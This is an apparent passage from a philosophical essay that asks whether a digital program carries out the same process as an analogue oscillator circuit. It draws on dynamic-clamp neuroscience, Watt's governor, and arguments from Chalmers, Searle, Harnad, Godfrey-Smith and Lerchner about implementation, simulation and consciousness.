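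The match is only approximate because the loop takes time. If each measurement affects the output one sample (20.8 microseconds) late, the extra capacitor behaves partly like a resistor in the calculation, and the swing shrinks by about 6% every cycle unless the calculated active element makes up the loss. With a coil at the terminal instead, the same delay would make the swing grow. The smoothing filter adds its own delay, which can make these errors several times larger.

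A real circuit with an extra 2 µF would still oscillate, at about 577 cycles a second. But in the simplest version of the feedback program, any extra capacitor larger than the calculated 1 µF makes the loop unstable, and the output jumps back and forth between larger and larger values until the electronics reach their limit. Better programs can avoid this, but their programmers need to anticipate the problem.

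The sampling rate also limits how precisely the program can respond. If a five-microsecond pulse arrives at the terminal, the measurement includes the charge it delivered but doesn't show when in the sampling interval it arrived, which the analogue circuit's response depends on. Sampling ten times as fast would reduce both this uncertainty and the delay by a factor of ten.

Faster sampling doesn't help with effects that the programmer left out. If someone brings a piece of iron close enough to the coil to raise its inductance by 21%, the circuit drops to 909 cycles a second again. The feedback device has no coil for the iron to affect. Its designers could add a sensor for nearby iron and a rule for changing L. They could also add a temperature sensor, because warming a capacitor changes its capacitance. Each addition would reproduce one more of the circuit's responses. The circuit responds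 to the iron without any additions because the iron affects the same coil that sustains the wave.

### The dynamic clamp

Since 1993, neuroscientists have used a technique called the dynamic clamp to connect computers to living neurons in much the same way. A neuron's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and proteins in the membrane called ion channels let charged atoms through. The clamp repeatedly reads the voltage across the membrane, calculates the current that an absent channel would pass at that voltage, and sends this current into the cell through an electrode.

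For the simplest channels the calculation is one multiplication:

I = g · (V − E)

V is the measured voltage, E is the voltage at which the channel would pass no current, and g is its conductance, or how easily it lets current through. For a channel with a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and an E of −75 millivolts (mV), a reading of −50 mV gives a current of 0.25 nanoamps. For many channels, g also depends on the voltage and its recent history, and the computer updates g by solving differential equations.

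Sharp, O'Neil and colleagues (1993) used the clamp to make two neurons with no natural connection inhibit each other. The neurons came from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster that controls the animal's stomach. *The dynamic clamp comes of age* (Prinz, Abbott and Marder, 2004) describes a later experiment in which two lobster neurons joined in this way began to oscillate, each active while the other was quiet.

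Prinz and colleagues also describe a test similar to the one with the extra capacitor. GABA, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another, opens channels in a crab neuron's membrane. This lowers the neuron's voltage and makes it respond less to small pulses of current. When the clamp simulated the GABA channels instead, the experimenters saw both effects. A steady current could also have lowered the voltage, but it would not have weakened the response to pulses, because it would not have opened an extra path for current. The clamp reproduced the weaker response because it adjusted its current with every voltage reading.

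The clamp can also replace a channel that the neuron has lost. Lien and Jonas (2003), in *Kv3 potassium conductance is necessary and kinetically optimized for high-frequency action potential generation*, studied neurons that can fire very rapidly. They used drugs to block a type of potassium channel called Kv3, which made the neurons' electrical spikes broader and less frequent. When a clamp running at about 50,000 cycles a second supplied the missing current, the original firing pattern returned. The same artificial current also produced rapid firing in a different type of neuron that does not normally fire so fast.

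Speed was the main difficulty at first, and some of the earliest programs had to be written in machine language to run fast enough. By 2004, according to Prinz and colleagues, systems running under Windows made 2,000 to 20,000 updates a second, with occasional gaps when Windows gave the processor other work. More specialised systems reached 20,000 to 50,000. *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig* describes a system that approaches 100,000 updates a second for a single type of channel, with a delay of about ten microseconds.

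The closest parallel to the loading example is a clamp that imitates a larger or smaller capacitor. Pfeiffer, Barreda Tomás and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance*, first tested it on a resistor and capacitor standing in for a neuron. The capacitor measured 112.3 picofarads (pF), and after a change in current the voltage took 11.1 milliseconds to cover 63% of the distance to its new level. They then set the clamp to imitate 336.9 pF, three times the real value. The computer estimated the current from the change in voltage between readings and injected an opposing current to slow the change. The voltage now took 33.0 milliseconds to cover the same share of the distance, and the usual method of measuring capacitance gave 338.1 pF.

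The physical capacitor had not changed. When Pfeiffer and colleagues counted all the charge that reached it, including the charge from the clamp, the total was the same as before. It would have appeared to hold three times as much only if they had left out the clamp's current. The voltage behaved as it would with a larger capacitor, but the capacitor did not store the extra charge that a larger one would have.

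In living cells the imitation was less exact. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested 18 neurons from the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and set the clamp to values from 0.6 to 3 times the natural capacitance near the electrode. In 12 of the neurons, the measured change in capacitance matched the intended change with an average error within 10%. As expected, raising the capacitance made the neurons' spikes smaller, with their average height falling from 60 mV at the lowest setting to 22 mV at the highest. The clamp acts only at the electrode, so it did not change the capacitance further away, in the neurons' branches.

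The researchers also compared the clamp with a real change of capacitance in a computer model of a fast-firing neuron. With the capacitance set to 90 pF instead of 150 pF, the model's spikes were 45.7 mV high. A simulated clamp imitating that change at 20,000 updates a second made them 55.0 mV high, because it couldn't follow the fastest sodium current closely enough. At 100,000 updates a second, most of the difference disappeared. The feedback device has the same limitation, which shrinks as the loop gets faster.

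Even with a faster loop, the clamp would still differ physically from the part it imitates. Danielewicz, Girier and colleagues (2026), in *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, note that the clamp mirrors the effects of extra channels without putting any channels in the membrane. The clamp's current may also consist of different ions, because the electrode passes whatever ions its solution contains, while a potassium channel passes potassium. This could matter for any process in the cell that responds to potassium rather than to voltage.

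Researchers still use the method because it lets them change one current precisely and leave the others alone. Vasylyev, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Combined Nav1.7–Nav1.8 channel abrogation*, used it to look for better ways to relieve pain. They studied 24 rat sensory neurons and, with a delay of 20 to 25 microseconds, cancelled the currents of two sodium channels that help such neurons fire. Cancelling half of each current at the same time made the neurons harder to trigger, and the effect was on average 52% larger than the sum of the separate effects. Completely cancelling the current of one channel had almost no effect in some neurons but raised the current needed to trigger a spike nearly tenfold in others.

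These experiments show that a calculated current can take part in a living cell's electrical activity, and that the cell's response affects the next calculation. But in each experiment the computer supplies only one or two components, and the neuron supplies the rest, including any that nobody has described. A program that replaced a whole neuron would have to be much more complete.

### Watt's governor

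The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this kind of mutual influence central to a theory of the mind. His 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, compares two ways of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure vary.

A computational governor would work in a cycle. It measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the throttle valve, moves it and starts again. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor has none of these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

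With a for the angle of the arms and s for the speed of the engine, the arms obey

a″ = (ns)² cos a · sin a − (g/l) sin a − r · a′

The first term on the right comes from the spinning, the second from gravity and the third from friction. The gearing between engine and spindle sets n. The length of the arms is l, the strength of gravity is g and the amount of friction is r. On a spindle that turns once a second, arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees from the vertical. If the spindle turns 10% faster, they settle at about 66 degrees.

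The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine because it sets the valve. At every moment, each therefore affects how the other is changing, which van Gelder calls coupling. Van Gelder argued that this relation is too close and too continuous for the arm angle to count as a representation of the speed, and that the governor does not compute anything. In Tonneau's summary, van Gelder concludes that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer.

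In the best-known reply, published in 1998, the philosopher William Bechtel argued that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve depends on that information to work. Engineers put the arms there for this purpose. In the 2015 blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a psychologist who had long favoured van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel's paper may have been convincing on at least one point.

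*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) observes that both sides accept the close connection between governor and engine, but disagree over whether a computational description adds anything useful to a dynamical one. Bechtel's reply that a part can both represent something and act back on it seems right as far as it goes, since the governor's arms do both.

Van Gelder's comparison is also limited when applied to the oscillator, because the computational governor is coupled to the engine too. It measures the speed and moves the valve, and the engine's response changes the next measurement, just as in the feedback device. Coupling therefore distinguishes the circuit from the one-way device but not from the feedback device. Any remaining difference would have to be in how the responses are produced, since the feedback device measures and calculates in turn, while the circuit's voltage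 and current change together.

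## What it takes for two devices to carry out the same process

The feedback device slows down under a load much as the circuit does, but it has no coil. Whether it carries out the same process as the circuit depends on what has to match, and there are at least four candidates.

The output criterion requires both devices to produce the same voltage at the terminal, within some tolerance. The state criterion requires both to pass through the same sequence of abstract states, given a rule that matches one device's states to the other's. The intervention criterion requires both to respond the same way when someone changes something at the output or inside. The physical criterion requires the same physical quantities to determine the next voltage in both devices. In the circuit, these are the capacitor's voltage and the coil's current together.

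The table compares each device with the original circuit, starting with a second analogue oscillator of the same design.

| Device | Output | States | Interventions | Physical quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second analogue oscillator | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Program alone | None to compare | Same at each sample | No output to disturb; partly the same inside | Different |
| One-way device | Same | Same at each sample | Different at the output; partly the same inside | Different, apart from the output voltage |
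| Feedback device | Same | Same at each sample | Nearly the same at the output; partly the same inside | Different, apart from the output voltage |

The second oscillator meets every criterion, allowing for the small differences between any two sets of parts. The program alone meets the state criterion but fails the output criterion because it has no terminal. The criteria are therefore only roughly ordered from weakest to strictest. The one-way device and the feedback device both meet the output criterion, since an observer with a voltmeter cannot distinguish either one from the circuit.

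Sisini, Sisini and Sisini (2023), in *Theoretical limits of Virtual Reality*, give a mechanical example of how little the output criterion establishes. A builder fixes a small light to a spinning disc and hides the disc, so an observer sees only a light moving in a circle. The builder says the light is a particle orbiting a centre of attraction, and its motion fits that description. But if the observer stops the light with a rod, it stays where it is, whereas an orbiting particle would fall towards the centre.

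Wolman (2015), in *Simulation Quantization*, calls a simulation "extensive" if it matches only inputs and outputs, and "intensive" if it also matches the internal behaviour. The state criterion is one way to define this internal match.

### Matching the program's numbers to the circuit

The circuit's state at any moment consists of its voltage v and its current i. The program stores its latest number, x[n], and the one before it, x[n−1]. The latest number is the voltage. The current takes both numbers, because it depends on how fast the voltage is changing. For a wave of this frequency, the value one sample earlier is

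x[n−1] = cos(θ) · v + sin(θ) · i / (ωC)

Solving for the current gives the mapping:

v = x[n]

i = ωC · (x[n−1] − cos(θ) · x[n]) / sin(θ)

Here ωC is 6.28 milliamps per volt and θ is 7.5 degrees. Leaving out rounding errors, the mapping gives these values:

| n | x[n−1] | x[n] | Voltage (V) | Current (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000000 | 0.991445 | 0.991 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.130526 | 0 | 0 | 6.28 |
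| 24 | −0.991445 | −1.000000 | −1 | 0 |
| 36 | −0.130526 | 0 | 0 | −6.28 |

At n = 12 and n = 36 the latest stored number is zero, and the earlier one shows which way the current is flowing. If both were zero, they would correspond to an idle circuit.

One can test the mapping by starting from the circuit's voltage and current and getting the next pair of numbers in two ways. One can let the circuit run for 20.8 microseconds and then translate its new state into numbers, or translate the starting state first and then run one step of the program. Both should give the same pair. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, use a diagram with two such routes to describe how physicists test a theory. They count the results as matching if the difference is small enough for the purpose, so a larger difference is acceptable in a student's assignment than in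 a search for the Higgs boson.

A mapping can also do the computation itself. Suppose a machine only counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and someone maps each count n to the cosine of 7.5n degrees. The counter now matches the circuit's voltage, but only because the mapping does all the trigonometry. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, note that people very often rule out hiding a computation in the mapping, though they almost never state this. The mapping from the program to the circuit also does some arithmetic, about as much as one step of the program. But it applies the same formula to every pair, regardless of how many samples have passed, so the program still has to produce the wave.

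### What happens between the samples

The processor's intermediate steps complicate the match. Suppose the program keeps its latest number in memory cell A and the previous one in cell B. To update them, it computes the new number in a register, copies A into B, and then writes the new number into A. Between the two writes, both cells hold the same number. Just after n = 12 that number is zero, so for about a nanosecond the memory holds the pair that corresponds to an idle circuit, even though the real circuit's current is at its peak.

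The sensible response to this is to apply the mapping only when an update is complete, or to make it depend on which instruction the processor has reached, rather than to conclude that the program has stopped oscillating and started again. But then one state of the circuit corresponds to many states of the processor. *When Do Physical Systems Compute?* quotes the philosopher Matthias Scheutz, who argued in 2001 that implementation cannot be a one-to-one correspondence between physical and computational states. Scheutz proposed bisimulation instead, a relation in which several states of one system can correspond to one state of the other, provided that whenever either system changes state, the other can make a matching change.

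The circuit changes continuously between samples, and nothing in the program corresponds to that change. The mapping therefore matches the two devices only at the sampled moments, 48,000 times a second. A higher sampling rate adds more matching moments but doesn't make the steps between them any more alike.

### Chalmers's account of implementation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives the best-known account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The simplest case is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of internal states, inputs and outputs. For every combination of state and input, a rule gives the next state and the output. A physical system implements the automaton if its states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the automaton's so that every rule holds reliably. The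 system's current state and input must also cause the next state and output, as mapped, that the rule gives.

The requirement covers every combination, including those that never occur, because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Chalmers (1996) sets out and answers this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A warming rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states can be labelled to match the sequence of any automaton without inputs, just as they can be labelled to alternate between 0 and 1. If matching a sequence were enough, the rock would implement every such automaton.

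Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched the rock only to the states that the automaton goes through on one run. An automaton also has rules for what it would do from other states, and nothing makes the rock follow them. Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable, since a passing cloud could have put the rock in a state with no label.

The oscillator shows what the requirement adds. Three programs could produce the same wave:

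- A playback program steps through a table of 48 stored values and starts again.
- The recurrence program calculates each value from the previous two.
- A third program solves van der Pol's equation, including the term that regulates the size of the swing.

While nothing disturbs them, the circuit and the three programs have practically identical outputs. If someone adds charge to the circuit at the top of a swing, raising the voltage to 1.5 volts, the circuit returns to a one-volt swing over the following cycles. When the corresponding change is made to their numbers, the van der Pol program also returns to a one-volt swing, but the recurrence program keeps swinging to 1.5 volts for as long as it runs. In the playback program, changing one stored value to 1.5 adds a spike to every cycle and leaves the other 47 values unchanged. The table's entry "same at each sample" therefore holds for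 all three programs on an undisturbed run. If transitions from disturbed states also count, it holds only for the van der Pol program.

### Why the parts have to match as well

Chalmers found that even reliable transitions were not enough, because any system with a clock and a dial (a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is set to) implements every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs makes this harder, but a system that records all its inputs can still qualify too easily. Chalmers therefore moved to automata whose states have several components, and required each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system.

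By this standard, the recurrence program does not match the circuit part for part. In the circuit, the voltage is across the capacitor and the current flows through the coil, and adding charge to the capacitor changes the voltage without changing the current. But if someone changes only the program's latest number from 1 to 1.5 at the top of a swing, the mapping gives a voltage of 1.5 volts and a current of about −24 milliamps. The program then calculates a wave with a peak of just over four volts. Neither memory cell corresponds to the current, which depends on both.

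A slightly different program fixes this by storing voltage and current separately:

v[n+1] = cos(θ) · v[n] − (sin(θ) / ωC) · i[n]

i[n+1] = cos(θ) · i[n] + ωC · sin(θ) · v[n]

This program produces the same samples as the recurrence, but changing its voltage to 1.5 at the top of a swing now gives a peak of 1.5 volts. It also lacks the regulating term, which a full match would require. Two programs can therefore have the same output and the same sequence of states while only one of them has parts that correspond to the capacitor and the coil.

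Chalmers concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict. With virtual memory, for instance, a computer moves a stored value around without affecting the program. He also admits that the definition still lets in some false implementations, though these would grow larger than the known universe within a fraction of a second.

A different objection is that unused transitions should not matter at all. Suppose a program has special instructions for voltages above 1.2 volts that it never uses during an hour's run. If someone deletes these instructions beforehand, everything that happens in that hour can be the same, yet the computer no longer implements the same automaton. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, makes this kind of objection. Chalmers mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking an idle connection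 could change anyone's experience, and says the argument needs its own detailed treatment.

The objection is stronger against a theory of consciousness than against a way of classifying devices. Engineers routinely distinguish two machines by what they would do in an emergency, even if one never happens, but it is much stranger to suppose that deleting unused instructions could end an experience.

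### Interventions inside the device

The loading test at the output already distinguishes the one-way device from the circuit, but the feedback device nearly passes it. The result of a test inside the device depends on what counts as the same intervention.

If a program stores a number for L, raising that number slows its oscillation just as raising the coil's inductance in the same proportion slows the circuit's. A program can therefore match the circuit's response to an internal change, with or without a converter, but only for quantities it keeps separate. The recurrence program combines L and C in one coefficient, so doubling L and halving C leaves the program unchanged. The same change to the circuit leaves the frequency the same but halves the current for a one-volt swing.

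If "the same intervention" means doing the same physical thing, such as bringing iron near the coil, none of the programs can match the circuit, because they have no coil. This is why the entry in the table is "partly". The choice of definition matters for integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which the relevant changes are to the computer's physical parts rather than to the program's variables.

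### Ruffini's definition of computation

Giulio Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, takes the title from a claim by Godfrey-Smith and argues that it rests on too narrow an idea of computation. For Ruffini, computation is a relation between two dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule. A coarse-graining is a simplified description that groups many detailed states together. System A computes system B if there are coarse-grainings of both whose dynamics are identical:

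C(A) ≅ C(B)

When a computer simulates the ocean, a coarse description of the computer's registers changes in the same way as a coarse description of the water's temperature, salinity and velocity.

The relation is symmetric. If the computer computes the ocean, the ocean also computes the computer, and the same holds for the oscillator program and the circuit. Ruffini builds on Wolpert and Korbel's framework, but their relation runs in one direction. They group only the states of the physical system, which then has to follow every state of the abstract machine.

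Only some groupings of physical states produce a rule of their own. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) proves that a grouping does so if any two states in the same group always move to the same next group. Rounding the circuit's voltage and current to fixed levels fails this test, because two states that round to the same pair of levels can round to different pairs one sample later. Dividing the cycle of an ideal coil and capacitor into 48 slices of 7.5 degrees passes, because every state in one slice moves to the next slice one sample later.

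The playback program also cycles through 48 states, as would a carousel with 48 stops. At this level of detail, they all compute one another. If we put all of a system's states in a single group, the system never leaves it. Unless the definition excludes such groupings, everything computes everything else. Horsman and colleagues object to this kind of result because they think the claim that everything is computation is either false or trivial, and in neither case helps anyone study a particular system.

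Ruffini accepts that everything that changes over time computes something, but thinks the useful question is what kind of computation a system performs. Ruffini associates experience with computation that involves a compressed model of the world, a preference for some states over others, and planning that compares possible actions. Chalmers also accepts that every system implements some computation, but argues that the idea is not empty because few systems meet the constraints of a detailed computation. For example, very few physical objects could implement an automaton whose state has 1,000 components with ten possible values each. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, can accept a limited version of the claim that everything computes, but holds that a computing system must also represent something, which raises the question of whether computation depends on an observer.

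Ruffini concludes that saying consciousness is not computation amounts to saying that it is not physical dynamics, which no neuroscientist believes. This does not seem to follow, because by Ruffini's definition the circuit and the program share only a coarse description, which leaves out much of the physical dynamics of each. Godfrey-Smith could grant that a brain rhythm is a computation in Ruffini's sense and still hold that consciousness depends on some of the dynamics left out.

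### Magnitudes and digits

The physical criterion concerns which quantities cause a device's behaviour, and the philosopher Corey Maley's account of analogue representation helps to state it. On his account, an analogue device represents one magnitude by another. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* gives liquid thermometers and analogue clocks as typical examples. In a liquid thermometer, the column of liquid gets taller as the room gets warmer. In a digital thermometer, physical states stand for digits, and the digits stand for the temperature.

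The distinction between analogue and digital does not depend on continuity. Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, grants that analogue computation often uses continuous variables, but some historical machines described in *Analog Computation and Representation* worked in discrete steps. Similarly, a clock's second hand that jumps once a second has only 60 positions, but a larger angle still means a later time.

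The one-way device contains both digital and analogue representations. Its memory is digital no matter how finely it divides the voltage. The converter's output is already analogue, because a higher step stands for a higher number, and the filter only smooths the steps.

An engineer could build a stepped analogue memory that stores eight as eight high cells, rather than as binary 1000, and nine as nine high cells. With 65,535 cells, it could hold any 16-bit value. The number of high cells, a physical property of the memory, would rise and fall with the wave, although each cell would still switch between two fixed levels and logic gates would still compute the next value.

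Maley's distinction concerns representation, and an oscillator circuit by itself need not represent anything. It becomes an analogue representation when someone uses its voltage to stand for, say, the position of a child's swing. Maley (2021) argues in *The Physicality of Representation* that analogue media can represent without a separate, medium-independent level of description. If brain rhythms represent in this way, a list of abstract states would not fully describe how they do it, because it would omit which physical magnitude carries the information. That would be a reason to care about the physical criterion when explaining how a brain works, but not yet a reason to think the magnitude matters to consciousness.

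By the physical criterion, the program alone clearly carries out a different process, because patterns of bits determine its next value. The one-way device has the right kind of voltage at its terminal, but that voltage does not affect the next one. In the feedback device, the terminal voltage affects the next one, but only after the sensor has turned it into digits and the program has used them in a calculation.

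The criterion's strictness depends on how one names the quantities. An analogue computer built from integrators has voltages that rise and fall and directly drive one another, so it meets the criterion if the quantity is voltage, but not if the quantities are charge on a capacitor and current in a coil.

Chalmers would accept these verdicts but deny that they matter for minds. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying, digestion and electrical oscillation are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane could keep its internal pattern of interaction while standing on the ground, metal parts with the same pattern as a digestive system would not break down food, and a weight on a spring can have the same pattern as a coil and capacitor without any electricity. Chalmers argues that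 most mental properties are organisational invariants, mainly by imagining the gradual replacement of neurons with chips.

### How fine a match has to be

All of these criteria depend on grain, the level of detail at which one describes a system. The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith think this causes trouble for the idea of a functional duplicate, which philosophers often imagine as an artificial system that does exactly what a brain does in different hardware. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith argues that functional similarity comes in degrees, because one can describe what a system does more or less finely. He credits Cao with the objections to ignoring biological detail from which the argument grew.

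Timing is the simplest example. Some facts about timing in a brain clearly matter to how it works, such as whether two processes happen at the same time. Others probably matter very little, but a process that takes a millisecond longer is still slightly different. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of how exact the timing must be in a "perfect" duplicate is badly posed, because there are only systems that resemble the brain more or less closely.

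Chalmers's definition requires the right transitions in the right order, but does not specify how long they take. A fast processor without a converter could calculate a full second of the wave in well under a millisecond and then stop, and it would still have gone through the right states. It would not match under Wolpert and Korbel's definition, because they use the same time scale for the physical system and the abstract machine, although they say this could be relaxed. Neither choice is wrong, but a claim that the oscillator program and the analogue circuit carry out the same process is incomplete until someone specifies how closely their timing has to agree.

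Chalmers replies that biological systems are noisy. If a neuron receives the same input many times, its response varies within some range. An artificial replacement only has to stay within that range, not match the neuron's exact response on a particular occasion, because the neuron itself could have responded the same way if the noise had been a little different. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a mental process depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, since noise would destroy such precision.

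Godfrey-Smith accepts that noise plays this role but does not think it restores the idea of a perfect duplicate. One reason is that the noise is a fine-grained feature of how living systems work, and a computer has much less of it. Another is that neurons change through their own activity, so they do not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. The rules a replacement would have to follow keep changing and small differences accumulate, neither of which shows up when the two systems are compared on a single operation.

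For the oscillator, the noise reply works well. Suppose two circuits are identical except that one capacitor is larger by one part in a million. After an hour, one wave will be about 1.8 milliseconds behind the other, or nearly two full cycles. Requiring the one-way device to match the original circuit more closely than this would hold it to a stricter standard than a second circuit could meet.

But the circuit is an easy case, because its coil and capacitor are much the same after an hour of oscillating as they were before. A neuron's history changes how it responds, so a program would have to reproduce those changes as well as the neuron's current responses. Chalmers could extend the reply by requiring only that the program produce a history the brain might have had. The noise in a single response doesn't show whether a program could stay within that wider range for years, which is an empirical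 question.

Godfrey-Smith's argument removes one reason for assuming that biological details are irrelevant, but he does not claim that it shows they are important. A computer might still reproduce everything important, even if it could never be an exact functional duplicate. Anyone who thinks that the physical rhythm matters to consciousness therefore still has to give a reason.

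## Simulation, instantiation and what the converter adds

A familiar reason for caring about the physical process is that a computer only simulates it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He also noted that a computer can simulate the formal steps of lactation and photosynthesis without producing milk or sugar.

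The storm is only a comparison, and the argument behind it is the Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for matching one string of symbols to another by shape. The person follows the rules well enough to give answers as good as a native speaker's, but still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

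### Storms and sums

Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's article, with a reply, in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*. The best-known answer to the storm example, from the same book, is that some simulations are the real thing. For example, a simulated calculation is a calculation. Dennett asked whether anyone would complain that a computer that simulated a mathematician well produced only representations of proofs.

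Hofstadter and Dennett argue that any understanding in the Chinese room would belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper. They also accuse Searle of sleight of hand. They say he has readers picture someone working through a simple program, which would already take days or months by hand, and then substitutes a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker, whose rules might fill billions of pages. Searle replies that the person could memorise all the rules and still understand nothing. Hofstadter and Dennett doubt that anyone could memorise them, and think the intuition depends on forgetting how big the system is.

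Searle can accept that a simulated calculator calculates, but he denies that calculating in this sense amounts to thinking about numbers. A desk adding machine also calculates, without understanding that "4" means four. The two sides therefore agree about storms and adding machines but disagree about which of them a mind resembles, and neither example can settle that. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing a tikka masala, which a computer can't produce by simulating one, with digital currency, which is real currency. Whether a simulated mind is a real mind depends on the level of description at which consciousness belongs, which was the original question.

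### Which properties survive

The examples differ in why a simulation does or doesn't count as the real thing. A simulated calculation is a real calculation because calculating consists of going through states in the right relation to one another, and the simulating machine does that. A simulated curry isn't a curry because a curry has to be made of particular substances. Currency is a less helpful example than it looks, because digital money is money only as long as people accept it, and the same numbers in a video game buy nothing outside the game.

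A program can reproduce some of the circuit's properties but not others, because they are of different kinds. The table assumes a program that stores voltage and current separately and includes van der Pol's regulating term.

| Property of the circuit | Program alone | One-way device |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage peak a quarter of a cycle apart | Yes, as stored numbers | Yes, as stored numbers |
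| The swing returns to its usual size after a disturbance | Yes, if someone disturbs the numbers | Yes, if someone disturbs the numbers |
| Each second contains 1,000 cycles | Only if a clock paces the program | Yes |
| A voltage swings between plus and minus one volt | No | Yes, at the output |
| Energy passes between a capacitor and a coil's magnetic field | No | No |

The converter and its clock supply the third and fourth properties, but no converter supplies the fifth. Lerchner gives a medical example of the same partial success. A mechanical heart really pumps blood, but it doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. It would be odd to call its pumping simulated or to call the machine a complete heart.

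### A computed tone is a real sound

At 1,000 cycles a second, the one-way device's output is audible through an amplifier and a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker pushes the air back and forth, producing pressure waves about 34 centimetres apart that a microphone can pick up. These waves are as much a sound as those the same loudspeaker produces when it is connected to the circuit.

The weather program in Searle's storm example could similarly be connected to fans and sprinklers, which would make people nearby wet. Getting wet is not a good test for a storm, however, since a garden hose would also make them wet. In a thunderstorm, rising air cools, its moisture condenses, and the heat this releases makes the air rise further. The fans and sprinklers would reproduce some of the storm's effects without this cycle, using electric motors and water from the mains.

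Whether a computed version of something counts as the real thing depends on what the word for it means. A sound is a vibration in the air, whatever produced it, so a computed tone is a real sound. A simulated storm is not a storm, because "storm" refers to a process that sustains itself in a particular way. The same is true of "oscillation between a coil and a capacitor". Similarly, playing a recording of a violin produces real sound without a violinist.

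The slogan that simulations aren't the real thing is wrong about the voltage or sound that a program produces through a converter, but it still holds for the process that sustains the wave in the analogue circuit. If an experience required only the presence of a certain electrical wave, a converter could in principle supply that wave. A converter at the output would not be enough if the experience depended on how the wave sustains itself, because it would produce the wave without reproducing that process.

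### The robot reply and Harnad's transducers

Some of Searle's early critics proposed putting the program inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal connections to the things they stand for. Searle replied that this "robot reply" concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He also thought the camera and limbs wouldn't give the program understanding. The person in the room could be inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and sending out symbols that move the limbs, without knowing that there was a robot.

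Searle's room has a counterpart in the oscillator case. A clerk with a pencil works through the recurrence, spends two and a half minutes on each value and types it into a converter. After 48 values, or two hours, the voltage at the terminal has gone through one full cycle. The clerk need not know that the numbers have anything to do with voltage. The voltage still oscillates, though very slowly, and it would not do so without the converter. Searle claims that understanding is different, and that no equipment attached to the clerk's desk would produce it.

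The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a different lesson from the Chinese room in the late 1980s. He thought Searle's argument worked against pure computation because computation is the same whatever carries it out, so the person in the room can do everything the computer does. But the person can't take the place of a transducer, a device that turns one physical quantity into another, as a microphone turns air pressure into voltage. A program that simulates a microphone doesn't respond to sound, and neither does a person following the program's rules.

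Harnad argued that Searle's argument no longer applies if a mind consists partly of transducers. If the person in the room only receives the transducers' results as symbols, the person is doing just part of what the system does, so the person's failure to understand shows little about the whole system. If the person also does the transducing, for example by looking at the scene directly, then the person sees the scene.

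By Harnad's reasoning, the one-way device is not a pure computation. More programming could never replace its converter, because a simulated converter has no output voltage. This is a good reason not to call the whole device "just a program", but it doesn't make the device a promising candidate for a mind. Harnad expected thinking to depend heavily on transducers and other non-symbolic processes, not on a symbol-processing core with a few transducers attached, and the converter in the one-way device does nothing to produce the next value.

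### Lerchner's argument

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks Searle and others relied too much on the intuition that something is missing. *The Abstraction Fallacy* instead tries to show from the nature of computation that no program could be conscious. The argument has three main premises:

1. A physical system computes only if someone has sorted its continuous states into a finite set of symbols, and only a being that already has experiences can do this.
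2. The symbols have no causal power of their own.
3. Sensors and actuators change only the edges of the system. Between them, the program still works on symbols.

Lerchner calls the being in the first premise a "mapmaker" and its sorting "alphabetization". A transistor may settle near 5 volts for purely physical reasons, but only a mapmaker can treat every voltage near 5 as the symbol 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the machine, but it doesn't change the computation because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. The symbols stand for concepts, and Lerchner holds that concepts such as "red" come from experience. Lerchner concludes that consciousness must exist before computation, and that a theory deriving consciousness from computation reverses the order.

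The premise covers analogue machines too. The gears and springs of an analogue clock move, but they tell the time only because someone reads a certain angle of the hands as three o'clock. According to Lerchner, a fully analogue chip modelled on the brain would also need an interpreter as soon as anyone called one of its charges a "readout". So the argument gives the circuit no advantage as a computer, and any advantage it has over the one-way device must lie in its physics.

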